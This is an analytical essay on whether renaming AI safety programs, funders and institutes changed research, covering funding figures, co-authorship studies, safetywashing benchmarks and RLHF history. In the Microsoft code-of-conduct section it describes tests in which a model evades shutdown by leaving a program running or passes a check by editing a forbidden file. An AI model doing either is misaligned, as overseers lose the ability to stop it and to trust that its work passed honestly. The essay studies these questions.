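Alignment research is the better test of the renaming's effect, because it could easily have been dropped along with the word "safety". Kyle kept it in the institute's remit, warning in his letter that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the renamed institute, with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

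The call for proposals adopted some of the new vocabulary. The AI Security Institute (2025) asked for ways to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems". It wanted to know how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Apart from the word "security", these are questions alignment researchers were already asking. The institute also kept using older labels. Its page *The Alignment Project* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". "Safe" matches the institute's old name, "secure" its new one, and "beneficial" the Future of Life Institute's label from 2015.

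The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. Staff invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Sixty applicants, about one in 13, won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of roughly £450,000.

The institute described three of the winning projects in detail:

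- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and whether making it deliberately forget things could help to control it.
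- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

None of these is about fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, the subjects the new name was supposed to reflect. Bergemann and Morris's project is also a fairly clear case of recruitment, since it brings methods from economics to alignment. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Bengio was on the alignment project's advisory board, but the institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

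The institute's support for outside alignment research grew after it dropped "safety" from its name. The word "security" did not necessarily cause the growth, since the coalition's members, which included companies, charities and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, could have joined the same fund under the old name. But the growth is evidence against the idea that alignment research in government depended on the word "safety".

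In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the fund's next round would open that summer. By August it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute as a whole did not appear to be short of money. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government added £120 million in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing.

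In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute a "security research body" and advise it not to become a research funder, because funding research would overstretch its technical staff. They worry more about its access to unreleased models, which depends on the goodwill of AI companies. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. It mostly tests such models, so losing access could have changed its work far more than its new name did.

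### The US institute and its consortium

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study how to evaluate and reduce "safety risks". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

President Trump took office in January, and in February Axios (2025) reported warnings that NIST was about to lose many of its technical staff. In March, WIRED described a new agreement for the scientists and organizations that worked with the institute. According to EMEA Tribune's copy of the article, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritize "reducing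 ideological bias". The agreement also left out tools for tracing the origin of content and labeling synthetic content.

That last change affected topics as well as vocabulary. A research group that had joined to work on watermarks for AI-generated images would no longer find its subject in the agreement. But the agreement changed about three months before the institute's name did. The new government changed its priorities first, and the name change followed.

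The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a mix of old and new tasks. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden "backdoors" in foreign models, and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. The statement does not mention alignment or loss of control. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones.

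Some of the technical work could carry over. A method for finding a backdoor deliberately planted in a model might also help find a harmful goal that arose by accident during training. Choosing which models to examine, and for whom, is a political decision.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from reducing long-term risks to speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Each is partly right, because the institute's list of tasks still includes testing for dangerous capabilities but also includes opposing foreign regulation, which is hard to describe as the mission of a safety institute. MacKenzie's group had warned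 about staff losses in February, so it had reason to be relieved that the institute still existed.

The consortium of outside partners kept "Safety" in its name for another year, until it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. NIST said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption, and would help to carry out Trump's AI action plan (The National, 2026). Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

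The consortium now has six task groups, including one on the bias and limitations of generative AI and another on chemical and biological security. Bias had therefore returned as a subject a year after "AI fairness" disappeared from the agreement, though it may not be the same subject, since the administration had also asked scientists to look for ideological bias. The work before and after can't be properly compared because, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out, NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, even though the consortium had about 280 members by then.

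The administration did not object to every topic associated with AI safety. A week before the UK's Alignment Project launched, the White House had called for similar funding, according to Transformer. In 2026 CAISI, NSF and DARPA were planning a program for university research on interpretability, control and robustness against adversaries. Granted AI (2026), a company that sells tools for writing grant applications, put the awards at $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. The program was still only a plan, but it suggests that interpretability, which NSF had funded as part of "safe" AI in 2023, could keep its government support without that label. The plan also includes work on adversaries, which the 2023 program had excluded.

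### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy had helped fund the 2015 grants, the Berkeley center and NSF's program. On November 18, 2025, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, citing reasons unrelated to AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it had operated for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures but now worked with many donors. People often confused it with better-known organizations. It had also stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, so "open" no longer fitted as well.

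The main practical change was that the funder's programs became funds that other donors could join. Each fund now features its own selection of grants, and there is no longer one central database, so outsiders have more difficulty checking whether the new name affected what the funder pays for.

Its AI grantmaking certainly changed in size. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and building the field:

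| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected |

The total doubled in 2025, when the organization was called Open Philanthropy until the last six weeks of the year. It gives two reasons for the further increase in 2026. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, and they want the field to be ready for a wave of new donations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, connects that wave to the expected stock market listings of two AI companies.

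The grants also became larger and were approved faster. The biggest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, was recommended for more than $70 million over two years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after first talking with him.

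The new name might still have helped to attract other donors, which was its purpose. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) says that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, across all causes. However, Coefficient Giving (2025) said on the day of the renaming that this money had already more than doubled that year. So far, the evidence suggests that the organization changed its strategy before it changed its name.

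Coefficient Giving also kept the label "safety", which the British and American governments had dropped. In September 2026 it invited people to start new organizations, and the program's website, *Project Tailwind* (2026), calls for "ambitious AI safety initiatives".

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, an executive order directed US agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. In the debates of 2015, "superintelligence" meant a machine far more capable than people, but as a name for all AI it also covers simpler systems, such as software that reads handwritten addresses for the post office.

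This case is the closest of these to a change of wording alone. If an agency could fund research on spotting crop disease with AI in August, the definition did not stop it from funding the same research in October. On the same day, however, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that could also explain any later change in their safety work.

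To show an effect on research, someone would need to compare what agencies funded before and after the order. Specialists could sort a few hundred project descriptions by topic and method, with the terminology hidden. If they saw no difference between the two periods, the order would have only relabelled the research. If agencies had started to fund more work on very capable systems, perhaps because officials or applicants took the phrase literally, that would be some evidence that the order influenced which projects were funded.

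It is too early for such a comparison. The order was barely two months old in early December 2026, and in 2023 NSF gave applicants three months just to write their proposals. The order could also make an easy measure of interest in the older idea of superintelligence less reliable. Counts of federal grants with "superintelligence" in the title may soon include the crop disease projects too, as happened with "nano".

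### Microsoft's "humanist" AI

Microsoft's label came from Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft AI and had helped organize the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. In November 2025 he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits. About a week earlier, Microsoft had revised its agreement with OpenAI and gained the right to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. Microsoft created the team because of the new agreement, and the label influenced at most how Microsoft described the team's work.

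In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, and THE Journal, a magazine about technology in education, covered it in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules.

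The rules on shutdown and failure are technical requirements, because engineers can test whether a model meets them. To test the shutdown rule, they could give a model a long task, tell it to stop halfway, and check whether it has left another program running to finish the job. To test the failure rule, they could ask it to repair software when the only way to pass the final check is to edit a file it isn't allowed to touch. A model that follows the rule would report that it had failed.

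The ranking is harder to test because it depends on what counts as control. More control can make a system less useful, as with the household robot that asks before rinsing each plate. Even with control ranked first, engineers would still have to decide how much usefulness to give up.

None of this depended on the word "humanist", since the 2015 research priorities had already called for "corrigible" systems. Microsoft's rule differs from the off-switch argument for human-compatible AI, in which a machine lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. Under the draft, the model must accept shutdown even when it is confident that the person is making a mistake. This is closer to what Carey recommended, but Carey wanted a small, verified module, whereas engineers must still find a way to make a model obey a written rule.

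Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027, so the behavior of the company's current models can't show whether the code works.

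## Comparing the cases: money, papers and co-authors

A new name usually arrived together with a new budget or a new government, so the renamings since 2023 can't settle how much a label matters by itself. The older labels are easier to compare, because they differed in technical content and in the money that came with them. This table applies the tests for a distinct research program, and then the four possible effects on research, to each of them:

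| | Beneficial (2015 grants) | Human-compatible (Berkeley) | Human-centered (Stanford) | Human-centered (human-computer interaction) | Human-centric (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own problem | No: it covered many, from verification to unemployment | Yes: help a person whose goal is uncertain | No: three broad commitments | Partly: keep users in control of automated systems | No: seven mostly familiar requirements |
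| Own method | No: grantees used opposing methods | Yes: assistance games | No: each field kept its own | Partly: older user studies, adapted to AI | No: a voluntary checklist |
| Own test of success | No: "beneficial" had no formal definition | Yes: how much reward the person gets | No: no shared standard | Partly: user tests work, but the two axes don't rank systems | No: developers assessed themselves |
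| Selection | Some: nine of 37 projects seemed unlikely otherwise | Yes: the center needed the grant | Some: it ran projects no department would | Unknown: the label spread mainly through papers | Unknown: 53 partners got small shares |
| Relabelling | Some: a funder suspected it but gave no count | Little sign of it | Probably common: applicants could ignore the framework | Some: companies already used many of the principles | Probably common: partners could include existing work |
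| Recruitment | Strong: it made safety respectable | Strong: it trained doctoral students | Broad, but little of it into alignment | Some: workshops produced a joint agenda | Some: a conference outlived the grant |
| Exclusion | Work on making AI more capable | Little: it came to cover most of AI safety | Project leaders from outside Stanford | Hidden workers and non-users, often overlooked | Long-term risks, mostly left to a footnote |

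Only "human-compatible" AI passes all three technical tests, and it attracted much less money than Stanford's "human-centered" AI, which passes none. Open Philanthropy's two largest grants to the Berkeley center totaled about $17 million over ten years, while Stanford's institute took in about $265 million in six. An institute that serves a whole university can probably raise more than a research center under any name, but the vagueness of "human-centered" evidently didn't hurt Stanford's fundraising.

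A vague label didn't guarantee that a wide range of work would be included, either. The EU's expert group relegated long-term risks to a footnote, while the Berkeley center started with a precise idea and came to include most kinds of AI safety research. In both cases the people in charge decided what belonged, under a label that could be read in many ways.

### Who paid for the research

These programs were only part of a growing field. The most ambitious attempt to measure the whole field is a dataset that one person published on an online forum in July 2026. It covers 323 AI safety events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of organizations, publications and grants. The 79 grant entries total about $764 million, of which $415 million came from philanthropy, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a fund that AI companies set up.

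The compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 may be true of 2023, when the UK gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, but it is wrong for the next two years. Coefficient Giving says it committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, which is more than the dataset records from all governments in all years.

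The dataset contains only $177 million of individual grants from that funder for the entire period. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts its support for groups working on transformative AI at more than $205 million since January 2024 alone. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Several other entries also need correcting against what the funders themselves reported:

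| Item | Dataset | Funder's account |
|---|---|---|
| First grant to the Berkeley center | $5.6 million over two years | $5.56 million over five years |
| US program on "safe" AI | $20 million of government money | $5 million came from Open Philanthropy |
| UK Alignment Project | Government money | £5.6 million of the £27 million came from OpenAI |
| Open Philanthropy in 2024 | About $28 million for technical safety | $168 million, including security and building the field |
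| Open Philanthropy in 2025 | No total for AI | $351 million on the same basis |

The compiler had warned readers about the overlaps in the American and British programs. The warning matters because the UK's £100 million was the budget of a government body, and much of it presumably paid for that body's own staff and computers.

The dataset's most serious gap is that it omits what AI companies spend on their own safety research. This probably explains its strangest result, that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has many papers but little recorded funding. In 2025, 657 papers matched the search terms for interpretability, up from 69 in 2021, but the recorded grants for the subject total only $1.04 million. The compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict.

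That calculation assumes that every subject produces papers at the average rate for the field. For example, if the average were five papers per million dollars, a subject with $1 million and 185 papers would score 37. But much of the money that seems to be missing may have reached the field without being recorded as interpretability grants. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, and a general grant to a university center can pay for interpretability without appearing under that heading. The dataset also keeps investments separate from grants, and a single $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability startup, was almost 50 times the recorded grants.

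The paper counts depend heavily on the search terms. When the compiler searched for "interpretability" alone, the results included papers from all over machine learning, and narrower terms reduced the count severalfold. Like the counts of "nano" papers, these figures can't separate new research from old research under a newly popular phrase.

The number of papers using phrases specific to AI safety rose from 2,191 in 2024 to 3,813 in 2025. The British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, so researchers evidently weren't following governments in their choice of words.

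### Who wrote papers with whom

Labels could also divide researchers by influencing whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller tested for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics using the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They selected 6,442 papers on one or both subjects from a total of 102,329, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

For example, if there are ten pairs of co-authors, there might be five in which both people work on safety, three in which both work on ethics, and two with one person from each camp. Eight of the ten pairs are within a single camp, so the result is 80%. If the camps were the same size and co-authors were chosen at random, it would be about 50%.

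It isn't clear how the 83.1% figure accounts for researchers who belong to both camps. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. Those two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if the network contains only two groups, so the calculation seems either to omit the mixed researchers or to assign each of them to a camp. Omitting them would leave out the people most likely to connect the two sides.

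The study's other well-known figure is weaker than it looks. Roytburg and Miller examined the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chen, then Ben is the bridge between Ana and Chen. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridges, but in their detailed results it is the best-connected 5% of *authors* who account for 88.1%.

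When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so only 1.7 percentage points of the result seem to be related to safety and ethics. The rest seems to arise because any network of co-authors depends on a few prolific people.

The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are, so ethics researchers are slightly farther from each other than from the safety camp. At seven steps, pairs within a camp and pairs across camps no longer differ by a statistically significant amount.

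The result also depends on the labels because the method sorts papers by the terms they use. Roytburg and Miller made lists of safety and ethics keywords and scored each paper by the share of its matches that came from the safety list. The safety list includes "human feedback" and "scalable oversight", while "trustworthy AI" and "meaningful human control" are on the ethics list.

Sorting papers by keyword can put two teams in opposite camps even if they ran the same experiment. For example, two teams might both test whether doctors catch errors in AI-written letters. One applies for European money and writes about trustworthy AI and meaningful human control, while the other writes about scalable oversight for a safety workshop. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of human checkers more than 90% of the time, but the keywords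 still determine each remaining paper's camp.

The study is also little help with the "human-centered" label, because the published keyword lists don't include it and CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, isn't one of the 12. Safety and ethics researchers seem to prefer their own side, but the divide is probably less extreme than it looks from the headline figures, and nothing in the data shows that a label caused it.

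### How the safety community formed

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, looked at how AI safety researchers came together. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, she worked on the project with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) discusses the special issue in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

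Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its main ideas came from effective altruism, concern for the distant future and the study of human extinction. Four activities held the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

In "AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed", an episode of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed explained how people typically joined the AI safety community. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read the same blogs and a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and could then find jobs and grants within the same network. The community also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organizations. Ahmed said it "wasn't that big" when the research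 began in 2022 but was very well funded.

The researchers started with the FTX Future Fund, a charity that funded effective altruist causes until its parent company, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Starting there would tend to turn up people with ties to effective altruism, so the study is better evidence of how one influential part of the field recruited than of how people entered the field as a whole.

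Ahmed also told Overthink that the community's philanthropies had "spun up" a $20 million pool at the National Science Foundation. This slightly overstates their role, since they supplied only a quarter of the money.

Interviews in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) show why recruitment needed help. The paper reports that effective altruist funders saw a lack of academic expertise as the main obstacle in AI safety. Asked about doing AI safety research, one computer science professor said that "if I did, I would stop getting funding" and would not have the money to support as many students. A graduate student at first found the technical arguments unconvincing and came round to the subject mainly by thinking about the moral value of future people.

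A respectable label could reduce fears like the professor's. "AI safety" was itself a label, and for some years using it at a university carried professional risk.

By late 2025 the complaint had changed. An article in Transformer argued that the community had become so self-sufficient that its ideas no longer got enough outside scrutiny. Researchers could train, find funding and publish without leaving a small social circle, much of it in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability were reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with the older field. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, in which scientists tended to find the results they hoped for.

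People in the field mostly defended the reasons for its insularity rather than denying it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just been hiring, said it was much easier to assess someone he already knew. Adam Gleave, the Berkeley graduate who founded FAR.AI, said that university computer science wasn't set up to pay for the largest experiments.

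These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't answer the complaint about scrutiny. A researcher can post a paper online today and still ask a stranger from another field to criticize it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding mainstream publications. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

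### Whether safety benchmarks measured safety

Relabelling took a different form with "AI safety". Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether the benchmarks researchers used to measure safety measured anything beyond a model's capability. If they didn't, a company could get a higher "safety" score by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

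Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. They combined these into a capability score for each model, then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

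| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
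| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without discrimination | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so several "safety" benchmarks measured capability at least as well as the capability tests did. The bias benchmarks, which belong to the ethics side of the field, were mostly more distinct from capability than the benchmarks for alignment with human preferences were.

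A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities, just as crash tests would still be worth running if newer cars were both faster and safer. If more capable models hold fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should not count that improvement as a result of safety research, since it would have happened anyway.

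Some of Ren and colleagues' examples are also a little unfair. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers borrowed for experiments on oversight. To measure oversight itself, they would need to check how much a technique helps people judge answers they can't verify alone. A benchmark that mostly tracks capability across 26 models can still help compare two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues show this with one measure of how well models judge their own uncertainty.

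Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and proposed defining AI safety as research goals that experiments can separate from general progress. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a much broader definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They found this in tension with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. The two definitions would often classify projects differently. For example, a project to stop a medical chatbot from inventing drug doses aims to reduce harm, but it might fail Ren and colleagues' test because a more capable chatbot would probably invent fewer doses anyway.

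The word "safetywashing" soon took on a looser meaning too. Transformer uses it for companies that warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the right people to build the dangerous technology. Correlations can't confirm or refute this use of the term, because it is a complaint about public relations.

### RLHF, from a safety project to standard practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best test of whether the labels influenced methods, because it began among people close to the labelled programs and became standard across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants funded value learning projects by Stuart Russell and Owain Evans, and gave Paul Christiano $50,000 to study human oversight. In 2017, Christiano, by then at OpenAI, wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Leike and other colleagues, which brought RLHF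 to modern neural networks.

They wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily specify, such as a backflip. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a good backflip, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. The method repeats three steps:

1. The system tries things out in a game or simulation.
2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
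3. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices, and the system trains to earn more of the predicted reward.

The network turns rewards into predictions with this formula:

P(A over B) = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person prefers clip A, and *R* is the total reward the network assigns to a clip. If the network assigns 2 to clip A and 1 to clip B, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's estimated reward and raises B's.

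The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system given the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in the same experiment.

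It could also go wrong in ways alignment researchers would recognize. In one experiment, a program stood in for the human judges and gave feedback only at the start of training. A system trained this way to play the table tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

In their paper, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of giving machines the wrong objective. They also described their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. But they said that their basic approach matched that of papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed a 2012 paper co-written by Alan Fern, whose work on digital assistants anticipated the assistance game. This earlier technical work was available before anyone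 offered grants for "beneficial" AI.

The connection to labelled money is similarly indirect. Christiano and colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for a supportive research environment and named no grant, although they thanked Evans for reading a draft. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in March 2017, but the paper came out that June, so most of the work had probably been done before the money could make a difference. The 2015 grants may have helped keep Christiano in the field, but his award was for a different proposal, and $50,000 is a small sum to credit with a method used throughout the industry.

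RLHF remained a fairly small topic for several years. The July 2026 dataset contains 25 papers on RLHF and related preference methods from 2021 and 43 from 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. The count rose to 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. By then RLHF was a normal part of building a commercial chatbot, and a researcher could spend years improving it without thinking about AI safety.

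It is hard to say whether that was a success for alignment research. Companies adopted a technique that safety researchers had developed, and it made models better at following instructions, but the companies had an obvious commercial reason to adopt it. Ren and colleagues describe the argument that aligning a model with people's preferences about code and summaries is really "business alignment", and their results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena fit that argument fairly well.

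### Labels compared with computers, language models and jobs

Labels did not determine which methods prevailed. RLHF did better than assistance games, even though assistance games had a famous advocate, a dedicated center and a name that described their aim. RLHF had no institute named after it, but it worked with large neural networks and was immediately useful in products. Until recently, assistance games were hard to solve in anything larger than a small grid.

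Other subjects followed a similar pattern. MIRI's mathematical work on idealized agents received one of the larger 2015 grants but had little to do with language models, and the institute turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Interpretability research grew quickly with very little recorded grant money, partly because researchers now had powerful models to study. The timing also points to language models as an explanation. The number of RLHF papers grew fastest in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, rising more than sixfold in a year when no important label changed.

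Access to computers influenced where the work happened. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report little more access than academics. Pay also draws researchers to industry, because the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

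An employer can also exclude research more effectively than a grant call can. Researchers can take a proposal that doesn't fit a call to another funder, but they may have nowhere else to take a project if their employer owns the model and the results. A former OpenAI employee said that lawyers, policy staff and communications staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

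Fashion among a few employers and funders probably matters as well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the safetywashing paper, blamed the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks isn't neutral, since he prefers other research, but these causes are hard to compare because the companies hired people whom the philanthropies had supported, and the philanthropies took advice from people at the companies.

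The strongest argument that the labels mattered is that they had their effect earlier, before there were many jobs to compete for. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, declined in 2011 to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people well placed to judge its mission endorsed it. Taillandier and colleagues report that he later credited the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with changing his view of where the relevant expertise lay. Open Philanthropy then became the field's largest funder.

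That possible effect is much larger than anything the $7 million in grants could have bought directly. If the letter had been about "AI risk", it might not have been signed by some of the mainstream researchers whose signatures Karnofsky had previously found missing. But he named *Superintelligence* alongside the letter, and that book used no reassuring language.
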